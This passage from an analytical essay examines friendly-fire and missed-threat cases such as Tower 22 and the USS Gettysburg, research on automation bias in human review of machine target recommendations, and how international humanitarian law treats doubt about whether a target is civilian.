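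The Army's investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained under freedom of information law, did not fully support either account. About four minutes before the explosion, a radar screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The night crew and a powerful camera were following an American drone as it came in to land. The American drone therefore distracted the crew, but the investigators did not find that the crew had confused it with the attacker. The attackers may have timed the strike to coincide with the landing.

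The crew told investigators that they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens. They described two objects, which they had taken for birds or thought too far away to matter. Their radars could not classify an object as a drone. An airman who served at the base in 2023 told The Intercept (2024) that equipment there was unreliable then and that one radar was broken 80% of the time.

The base could jam a drone but could not shoot one down, because Army Central had refused its request for a system to do so four months earlier. The crew could still have ordered everyone to take cover, but nobody gave the order, even though about 90 minutes before the strike the crew had received a report of threats posted by local militias. An enlisted soldier was in charge of the shift instead of an officer, and the crew did not feel they had the authority to make important decisions. The investigators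 blamed the crew for not assessing the contact and the base's leaders for poor training and unclear roles. They also noted exhaustion, and the Army later cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight.

A call to take cover requires much weaker evidence than a decision to fire, because in a false alarm some 350 people would only have lost a little sleep. If missing an attack is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 0.5%. Frequent false alarms would eventually make people slow to respond, but when an unidentified object approached the base after a specific warning, the probability of an attack must have been well above 0.5%.

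Israeli operators made a comparable mistake in July 2024, when a drone launched from Yemen struck Tel Aviv. An air force official told Janes that the system had detected the drone a few minutes before it arrived, but a person classified it as harmless. The air force relied on operators, not software, to tell aircraft, birds and clouds apart.

### The Gettysburg fires on its own jets

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group whose weapons they had been facing that night. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times, the ship also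 targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

Several sources of identification had failed at the same time. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the investigation published in December 2025, describes repeated faults in the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and in Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane was also having trouble with its radar.

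The sailors on watch did not know that their IFF system was not working, so they misinterpreted the lack of a reply. When the equipment is broken, friendly and hostile aircraft both appear silent, so the silence is not evidence of either. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. A person or system on the ship had tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

Self-defence rules allow a crew to shoot at an incoming missile, so the legal question was easy once the crew wrongly believed they faced one. They had little time to correct the mistake, as the two launches came about a minute apart. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle for the strike group did not order a halt for almost five minutes.

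The Navy blamed poor preparation as well as equipment. In a statement quoted by Janes, it cited too little joint training, weak cohesion in the strike group, and crew members who did not challenge one another forcefully enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

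Investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain far more harshly than Crowe had judged Rogers. They compared the captain's decision with all the information available to him and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". Crowe had judged Rogers by what was in his mind at the time and found "no other prudent or responsible course". Rogers might have fared worse under the Gettysburg standard, because his ship's consoles showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting an ordinary air traffic code. Neither standard is obviously wrong. Captains who expect to be judged on all the available information have more reason to find out before a crisis whether their equipment and crew are reliable. But nobody can check every reading in under a minute, and Crowe's standard allows for that.

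### Where the errors arose

Investigators usually found several causes, and the same cause could lead one crew to fire and another to hold back.

| Case | Sensor or equipment fault | Software classification | Human misreading | Rule | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | No radar warning of the missiles | No known error | Expected the jet to pass | Permitted firing first, but crew did not | Late radio challenge |
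| Vincennes, 1988 | One stray IFF reply | No known error | Saw a descent that did not happen | Contacts from Iran assumed hostile | False reports repeated to the captain |
| Tornado, 2003 | Failed IFF on the jet | Labelled the jet a missile | Trusted the label | Too little protection for friendly aircraft | No direct link to headquarters |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Possible radar interference | Probably showed a missile | Accepted the missile report | Rapid launch against missiles | Order to get ready may have caused the shot |
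| Flight 752, 2020 | Misaligned radar, according to Iran | No known error | Mistook an airliner for a cruise missile | Operator fired without required approval | Message did not reach the command centre |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Radar could not classify drones | None available | Overlooked or dismissed the contact | Unclear authority to raise the alarm | No order to take cover |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF, data link and radar problems | Fault in handling IFF data | Mistook jets for missiles | Crew skipped required checks | Faults unreported, cease-fire calls missed |

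Better radar alone would have prevented few of these mistakes. In most cases the radar showed roughly where the contact was, but the crew lacked reliable information about whose it was or what it was doing.

Three of the five mistaken attacks hit aircraft on their way home. Like an attacker, a returning jet flies towards the bases and ships that air defences protect, and it may be descending and damaged as well. At Tower 22, a landing aircraft instead drew attention away from an attacker. Commanders usually know when their own aircraft are due back, so they can assign someone to follow each one until it lands and check its IFF on the way. After the loss of the Tornado, the RAF decided to check IFF after take-off.

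A person approved the specific target in at least four of the five mistaken attacks, with the F/A-18 case as the possible exception. These cases are therefore poor evidence that automatic modes are more dangerous than human decisions, although the Tornado case shows how software can lead people towards a bad decision.

### What the cases leave out

All seven cases became public because something went badly wrong, so they can show how mistakes happen but not how often crews or automatic modes make them.

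In April 1988, during fighting in the Gulf, an Iranian F-4 fighter ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching the USS Wainwright, which fired and damaged it. The crew acted on the same two signs, silence and a closing course, that misled the crew of the Vincennes less than three months later. Few people study the Wainwright's decision because its target really was a fighter. Judging how reliable the two signs are requires both cases, since the Vincennes alone would make them seem worthless and the Wainwright alone would make them seem more reliable than they are.

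Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on what one counts. The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly aircraft at 18% of the system's engagements, a rate that the Army considered unacceptable. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and held fire on six others because of where they were going to land. Nine missiles and two friendly aircraft make 11 engagements, of which two is 18%. Adding the six correct decisions to hold fire reduces the share of mistakes to 12%. By the US Air Force's count, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000 sorties. The 18% figure is useful to a commander deciding how much to trust a launch. A pilot can use the rate per sortie to estimate the risk of an average flight, but it understates the danger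 near a battery because the total includes flights that never came within range of one.

Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg incident, according to the Navy's investigation. Such counts are rare, and militaries seldom publish which weapons mode a crew used in a successful defence or how close they came to firing at something harmless. They usually mention it in a press release when an automatic system correctly destroys a missile, but they don't report when one correctly ignores an airliner.

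Investigations have a related weakness because they start with an accident and look backwards for causes. The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing for weeks before its crew shot down a friendly jet. At Tower 22, tired people also worked 12-hour night shifts when nothing happened. To measure how much such conditions raise the risk, investigators would need to know how often those conditions occur on uneventful days.

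Governments also investigate their own forces and decide what to release. The US Army withheld more than half of its 4,500-page report on Tower 22, and the Navy removed names and disciplinary measures from its report on the Gettysburg. American investigators in 1988 had no access to the Iranian airliner's flight recorder. The most useful missing records are probably routine ones, such as logs of every contact that a ship's automatic mode would have attacked if the crew had switched it on. A navy could compare those logs with what the contacts turned out to be and calculate the mode's error rate.

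## Does human confirmation catch the machine's errors?

A person who reviews a weapon's proposed targets can catch its errors only by knowing or noticing something the software missed. The reviewer also needs enough time to look and must be free to refuse. An officer who just reads the label on the screen and presses a button brings almost no new information to the decision, but could bring some by asking air traffic control about a late flight.

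Human confirmation can only stop shots that the software proposes, so its value depends on which ones the reviewer stops. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are attackers and 10 are harmless. If the reviewer rejects six of the harmless targets and nine of the attackers, the review is worthwhile only if hitting a harmless target is more than 1.5 times as bad as sparing an attacker.

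Suppose engineers improve the software until only one proposal in 100 is wrong, while the reviewer still refuses 60% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer saves six harmless contacts and spares 99 attackers. For the review to do more good than harm, hitting a harmless contact would have to be more than 16.5 times as bad as sparing an attacker. Better software can therefore make a previously useful reviewer do more harm than good.

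### How people respond to bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to useless advice from a robot. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a simulated missile.

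When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their answers 58.3% of the time, and the 423 people in the second did so 67.3% of the time. In those rounds, accuracy fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. People were less willing to reverse a civilian identification than an enemy one, so they showed some caution about killing.

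The participants had little way to judge the robot's accuracy, so gullibility alone does not explain their trust in it. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them how often, and they never learned which answers were right. If its errors had been independent of theirs, a robot with 90% accuracy would have agreed with a typical participant in the first experiment about eight times in 12. The random robot agreed about six times, and few people would notice the difference. A crew using new software in an unfamiliar place could have just as little evidence of its accuracy.

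When a system is usually right, people who check its answers can be less accurate than the system alone. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 adults whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have reached 92.3% by accepting every one.

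Participants did not make up for this by catching the system's errors. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% for pairs shown for ten seconds and by 44% for pairs shown for two. The difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because the system made only two errors at each speed. Participants who had been guessing changed their answers to match the system on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of those it got wrong. Those who had felt sure did so on 6.7% of each. Participants seem to have deferred to the system when they doubted themselves, whether or not it was right.

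*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), a student-newspaper opinion piece, reports a clearer effect of time pressure. It cites Wharton business school research in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would accept an AI's wrong answer.

Expertise helps people catch a machine's errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. When a supposed AI system gave a wrong suggestion, accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

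### Do soldiers do better?

The largest experiment with a military task used civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst. After AI advice, about 20% of people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers, compared with 25% of those with a moderate background and 16% of those with the most.

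Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The results for people who had done badly in practice rounds are more telling. Among them, those with more AI background made better use of the advice, and their accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. In a statistical model restricted to wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

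Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but the trial counts suggest that this figure includes people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. This makes the study poor evidence about how often people reject good advice, though it is still decent evidence about how often they accept bad advice.

It also doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians and scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with the civilians' 52%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but cadets may differ from civilians in other ways. The cadets also have little in common with sergeants who have watched the same radar screen for years.

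The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. (The paper's tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages.) Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behavior as well-judged trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An accurate test result could mislead a crew in the same way. Shaya's radar software, for example, did well on familiar scenes and badly on new ones.

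People may also defer more than they admit. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants doubted a robot's moral judgement, and none reported following it blindly. But Holbrook's participants reversed most of their answers when a robot disagreed. The tasks differ, but an operator's stated distrust of the machine is weak evidence of what he will do at the console.

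### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants in these experiments were not under attack and did not risk a court martial for refusing. They worked alone and could not radio the aircraft or ask another ship. Real crews have more ways to discover an error but also more reasons to accept it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned in training to trust the system.

Bad advice was also common in the aircraft experiments, whereas a good military system may rarely be wrong, leaving its operators little practice in spotting a wrong label. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

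Another gap is that Kahn and colleagues tested whether people accept a wrong recommendation, not whether they overlook a threat because the system didn't flag it. Human confirmation can't catch a threat the system misses, because nobody gets a target to review.

Fatigue can also make human confirmation less reliable. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an undersea detection task in which software pointed out possible threats. The cues did not improve detection when participants were alert, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Asking a tired operator whether they are sure may therefore fail to catch a false alarm.

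### Thousands of targets a week

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can find up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage. People still check the targets, but the article warns that exhausted analysts may approve recommendations they cannot properly reassess.

At 12,000 a week, a new target appears every 50 seconds on average. If each check took five minutes, the work would require 25 people working 40-hour weeks, or 1,000 hours in total. An army could staff that, so the total alone does not make proper review impossible. The harder problem is that targets may appear in bursts and move before anyone looks at them. The article establishes a risk of rubber-stamping in Ukraine but not its extent, because it does not report how long analysts take or how many recommendations they refuse.

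American forces have used software to reduce the number of people involved in targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. This reduction also leaves far fewer people who might recognise a mistake. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

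Sources disagree about whether human reviewers have already rubber-stamped machine suggestions in Gaza. The Cipher Brief treats this as established fact. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to check suggestions from Lavender, Israeli software that searches for suspected combatants, were probably wrong. They attribute the outcome to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, more attentive reviewers applying the same standard would have approved many of the same targets.

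The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed 168 people, suggests another limit of human confirmation. Gupta cites press reports that American investigators believe US forces were responsible, and that a preliminary review pointed to an intelligence error about the location. The site had probably been on American target lists for years, and it is unclear whether Maven proposed it. Whoever approved the strike did not catch the error, and a reviewer who sees only the target file cannot tell that it is out of date.

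### When every source agrees

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he describes a decision he made twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

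Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He still opposes letting machines make the decision in close ground combat, although he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in well-organised airspace.

His story doesn't show whether human confirmation catches a machine's errors, because no machine took part. His three reports also may not have been independent. The intercepts may have led his snipers and gunners to expect an enemy on the ridge, and a reviewer who counted three agreeing reports would have approved the shot as well.

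The better argument for human judgement is that people may know context the machine lacks. Ramos imagines a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier who has patrolled that street for a month may know that children always play there, or that today the other families have stayed indoors. Neither fact is in the sensor data about this child. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) likewise warns that software's outputs lack the context people need to understand behaviour. People can also respond to situations that no designer foresaw. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) gives the usual example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false.

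Ramos is less convincing when he says the sky is orderly enough for machines to tell objects apart, because the Vincennes, the Patriots and the Gettysburg all fired on aircraft that posed no threat.

Critics of confirmation reply that a rushed approval takes time without adding knowledge. It can also make earlier checks less careful, because the people preparing a target expect the final reviewer to catch their mistakes, while the reviewer assumes they have already checked. Bode warns that such a reviewer may be "ornamental". The Cipher Brief adds the case of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which is designed to destroy incoming drones without approval for each one. In a mass attack, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

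That argument is strong for Octopus, because a mistaken shot at a drone kills nobody on board. It is much weaker when the target is a crewed aircraft or a person on a street, where the context Ramos describes can decide whether someone innocent dies. Even then, confirmation helps only if the reviewer has that context.

### Designing a better check

**Showing evidence instead of a verdict** gives the reviewer something to examine. A Patriot screen might have shown the Tornado's speed, height and missing IFF reply, with a note that the missing reply had already contributed to the label "missile". Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs which encourage people to verify the machine's output independently. According to the same research, simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The most useful display would therefore highlight evidence that doesn't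 fit the label and anything the software has not checked.

**Judging before seeing the advice** did not stop many participants in the Holbrook, Horowitz and Hua studies from giving way to it. Hua and colleagues point to earlier studies that did better by combining the person's and the machine's independent answers statistically, without letting the person revise. The person still has to be good at the task. In Hua's experiment, even participants who felt "definitely" sure were right only 73.9% of the time at first. If their errors were independent of the system's, the system would be right in about 81% of their disagreements. Such a person should rarely overrule the system based on the same picture, but someone who has the airliner's flight plan should overrule it.

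**A forced delay** gives people time to think. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying one. They cite an experiment in which measures to encourage deliberation reduced overreliance on AI, although the task was planning healthy meals. In Hua's experiment, showing faces for ten seconds instead of two raised final accuracy only from 77.6% to 79.8%. A delay is more promising if the crew uses it to get new evidence.

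A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers work independently. If each refuses 60% of wrong targets and 10% of right ones, and either can veto a shot, the pair stops 84% of wrong targets and 19% of right ones. But a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval is no longer independent. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, advice from a supposedly well-trained human analyst changed more answers than advice from an equally well-tested AI. The petty officers on the Vincennes who backed up a false report that the aircraft was descending may also have been following a colleague. Giving reviewers separate screens would help, though separate sources of information would help more.

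**Approving the area and conditions beforehand** lets people make the judgement without time pressure. The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026) argues that commanders already do this when they set a weapons control status. The column would allow autonomous attacks on warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, but require a person to authorise each engagement in central Tehran. Ramos similarly distinguishes open ocean from city streets.

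As with the Captor mine, this depends on almost nothing harmless entering the area. It also doesn't prevent people from choosing the wrong area. In Zaporizhzhia, people had sent the drone to a petrol station. Commanders can be as trusting as operators, and Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, sees the greater danger in generals who rely too much on their dashboards. Mistakenly approving an area can cause many bad attacks before anyone notices, rather than the single bad attack that results from mistakenly approving one target.

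Militaries could measure which of these designs works. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argues for judging human control by whether it reduces mistaken attacks, and for putting safeguards in place well before the final approval. In exercises, trainers could add known false targets to those under review and count how many the reviewers correctly refuse and how many real targets they refuse by mistake. They would have to run these tests late in a night shift, with the usual number of targets waiting.

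## What does international law require when there is doubt?

Anyone who decides what to do about a doubtful target, whether at the console or years earlier, must obey the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must check their targets as far as they can and treat a person as a civilian if doubt remains. The Protocol does not define how much doubt is enough to require this treatment, and lawyers still disagree about it.

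### Checking and presuming

Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given humanitarian and military considerations. Attackers must use information from every source reasonably available. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, so instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own.

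How much checking this involves depends on time and equipment. A crew with an hour might send a helicopter to look at an unknown vessel, while a crew with three minutes may only have time for a few radio calls. Both crews could have done everything feasible, although one would know far more than the other.

The doubt rule covers the uncertainty that remains after these checks. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52's presumption for objects is narrower. It covers only things that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when there is doubt about whether the enemy is using them for military action. If soldiers suspect enemy troops have moved into a school but can't be sure, they must presume it is still only a school.

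The wording of Article 52 fits an ambiguous radar contact less well. It deals with doubt about how someone is using an object of a known kind, but a crew that cannot tell an airliner from a bomber is unsure what the object is. Article 50 offers more protection, because it is also unclear whether the people on board are civilians.

Most of these rules also concern civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which the Red Cross's 1987 commentary describes as slightly less demanding than all feasible precautions. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, extends the presumption about use to civilian ships and aircraft, but it is not a treaty.

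### The American position

The United States has never ratified Protocol I. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, notes that two of the protocol's principles still bind the country as customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as obligatory. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

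In its Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. Critics of that passage included Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University. The Pentagon revised the passage in July 2023 and now instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

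| Text | Presumption in case of doubt | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, 1977 | Civilian | In case of "doubt", which the treaty does not define |
| British statement on ratifying it, 1998 | Civilian | Only if "substantial doubt" remains after checks |
| US manual, 2015 | None | Commanders act in good faith on the information they have |
| US manual, 2023 | Protected from attack | Unless available information indicates a military objective |

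The word "indicates" sets no level of confidence, so a commander with moderately strong evidence can probably do much the same as before. The change matters more when a crew has almost no evidence. Weapons free allows a battery to fire at an unknown aircraft, but under the 2023 text the crew would need some positive reason to think it hostile, such as knowing that the authorities had grounded every civilian flight. It would be hard today to defend an attack based on the directive that had the Vincennes treat every contact from Iran as an assumed enemy.

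### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable person would have concluded at the time, rather than by what turned out to be true. The best-known case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him in 1948 on the charge over this destruction. The judges thought that his decision might have been wrong but that the situation as he saw it could justify it.

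According to the Lieber Institute article, attackers must make reasonable assessments in good faith, using the information they have or reasonably should have. This test falls between the lenient standard Crowe applied to the captain of the Vincennes and the strict one investigators applied to the captain of the Gettysburg. The law doesn't require a commander to know everything on every console, but he can't use his failure to ask as an excuse.

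This extends to the limits of his software. The ICRC argues that users must understand a weapon's sensors, the features it searches for and its risk of error in the conditions where they use it. It considers activating a weapon without knowing what else might set it off to be an indiscriminate attack. An officer who relied on an accuracy figure from familiar scenes, without asking how the software performed elsewhere, would have trouble defending that decision as reasonable.

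Criminal courts apply a more lenient test. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. An attack can therefore break the doubt rule even though no court would convict the person who ordered it, which makes a lack of convictions poor evidence that commanders are respecting the rule.

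### Why no treaty names a percentage

The law does not require absolute certainty, as Trumbull points out, because commanders work with information that may be incomplete or wrong. If any doubt barred an attack, hardly any attack would be lawful. But a presumption of civilian status would mean nothing if a commander could attack someone who was probably a civilian. The required certainty must lie somewhere between those extremes, and no treaty specifies where.

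One reason is that commanders rarely have a trustworthy probability to compare with a fixed threshold. The probability depends heavily on the base rate and on whether the signs share a cause. A commander who wanted to attack could choose assumptions that put it above the threshold, and a court would have difficulty proving him wrong.

A numerical threshold for certainty would also permit a certain share of mistakes. If an army attacked all 12,000 targets that Ukraine's Avengers software can find in a week, and each identification was 95% certain, about 600 would be misidentified. Few governments would sign a treaty that allowed this, even if their forces did no better in practice.

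Without a numerical threshold for certainty, an officer who fires at 60% and one who waits for 95% can both claim to have acted reasonably, and the people who write a weapon's software get no guidance on which level to require.

### Should the level vary with the stakes?

In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a particular threshold that an attacker either meets or does not. They prefer to let the tolerable doubt depend on the circumstances, including the value of the target and the harm at risk. The firing threshold from decision theory varies with these factors in the same way.

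Suppose a crew is 70% sure that a lorry carries a missile launcher. If the launcher seems about to fire at a city, waiting could lead to hundreds of deaths. If it is parked in a field with nobody nearby, the crew can keep watching for an hour. A fixed standard of certainty would treat the two cases alike, and many commanders would ignore it when a city was under threat.

But if military value can lower the standard without limit, the doubt rule has no effect. For a dangerous enough target, following the threshold formula would mean firing at someone who was almost certainly a civilian, which Article 50 is meant to prevent.

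Haque objects on moral grounds. He holds that killing an innocent person is harder to justify than failing to save one, so soldiers may not trade civilian deaths against their own side's losses one for one. He would require a reasonable belief that the target is lawful before any deliberate attack. In the formula, this raises the loss from hitting a harmless contact and adds a minimum level of confidence that no military advantage can lower.

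Letting military advantage reduce the certainty needed to call something a target also risks counting that advantage twice. The rule against disproportionate attacks already weighs it against expected civilian harm, so an important enough target would justify both more bystander deaths and more doubt about whether it is a target at all.

The ICRC says that in case of doubt, attackers must assess whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack", and it considers this especially demanding for objects that normally serve civilian purposes. This position does not fully adopt either side's view. It allows attackers to consider context but does not explain how they should take military value into account.

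The most workable reading of the law probably sets a minimum level of certainty and raises it in some circumstances. A commander could never attack a contact that was more likely civilian than not, however valuable the target might be. He would need more certainty than that when more civilians were at risk or when he had time to check. This reading fits both the presumption of civilian status and the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. But states have not adopted it, and many people would consider a 50% minimum far too low when the contact might be an airliner.

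### Can software apply the doubt rule?

Engineers can program a weapon to hold fire when its confidence falls below a set level, but the ICRC denies that this amounts to applying the law. It describes decisions about a person's status as contextual and qualitative, and says they cannot be reduced to numerical values for a weapon to check.

Its examples are persuasive where people are the targets. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he means to sell them for his own gain but loses protection while he is helping the enemy, and a camera would record the same theft in both cases. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can move much like one raising it to shoot. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. The UN human rights office has also questioned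 whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

The argument is weaker for equipment. The Red Cross paper separates military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that become targets because of their location, purpose or use. A tank is almost always a military objective, so the software mainly has to recognise a tank. A civilian utility truck is a target only while enemy soldiers are using it, and fleeing families may drive the same model.

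For tanks, then, engineers can test much of what the doubt rule requires by measuring how often the software mistakes something else for a tank in the kind of place where it will be used. Somebody still has to decide what error rate is acceptable, and the law doesn't specify one. For borrowed trucks, even perfect recognition would leave the legal question open, because the software would identify the truck's model but not the driver's purpose.

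People also misjudge surrender and intent, so software should be compared with real soldiers, not ideal ones. Software has no fear for its life, and it can wait for a clearer view if its loss would cost only money. A designer could therefore program far more restraint than a frightened soldier would show. But this restraint depends on recognising doubtful cases, and classifiers often give unfamiliar objects a wrong label with high confidence.

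### When must someone resolve the doubt?

A soldier firing a rifle can see the target when applying the doubt rule. A loitering munition may not reach its target until hours after launch, and whoever launched it won't know which object it will strike.

The ICRC argues that each engagement by such a weapon is a separate attack, and that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. People must make the legal assessments, and activation is the last point when a person is certain to be involved. The paper compares this with the law on mines, where several rules that normally govern attacks apply when soldiers lay the mine. On this view, the commander must resolve any doubt before launch about everything that might trigger a strike in the area while the weapon is active.

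The paper acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins. If an attack began only when the weapon picked a target, a commander could launch the weapon and argue that the attack legally began later, when no human was there to make a judgement. The Red Cross view rules out this argument, but it has the odd result that, for a weapon launched at noon, whether an attack began then depends on whether the weapon finds something to hit at six.

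Trumbull's Lieber Institute article describes a hypothetical drone that searches for armoured vehicles. In tests it recognises 99% of them, but it mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He thinks a commander can reduce the risk by launching the drone at night, when the buses are empty, and by keeping it at least 500 feet from any school, because most buses park at schools.

Suppose the drone meets ten buses for every armoured vehicle and about half its attacks hit buses. If the exclusion zones change that ratio to one bus for every ten armoured vehicles, then with the same software only about 1% of its attacks will hit buses. The commander has removed most of the doubt before launch by changing what the drone is likely to meet.

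Flying at night spares the children, but an empty school bus is still a civilian object, and the doubt rule protects it too. Darkness reduces the harm from a mistake but doesn't make the mistake less likely, and could make it more likely if the sensors work worse at night.

Trumbull would probably call the attack lawful after these precautions. The ICRC might not, because it considers an attack indiscriminate if users can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. It wants commanders to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law, although it limits this to changes they could reasonably foresee. They disagree about whether a known 1% error rate is part of the uncertainty that remains with any weapon or makes an attack on a bus foreseeable.

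The number of strikes makes this harder. If each of 50 strikes has an independent 1% chance of hitting something civilian, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 40%. A commander who treats each strike as a separate attack would consider a 1% risk each time, while one who treats the mission as a single attack would have to accept the 40% risk.

Article 57 can also affect whether the commander may use such a weapon at all. The Red Cross argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse him from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely piloted drone is available and its operator could look at each vehicle before firing, the law may require the commander to use it instead. A built-in feature such as automatic shutdown does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

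This duty is the closest existing law comes to requiring confirmation. It depends on what is feasible, so it weakens during a mass missile attack or when jamming has cut every link. But skipping a human check on a single slow boat would be hard to defend, even where Directive 3000.09 allows it.

### Armed conflict and peacetime

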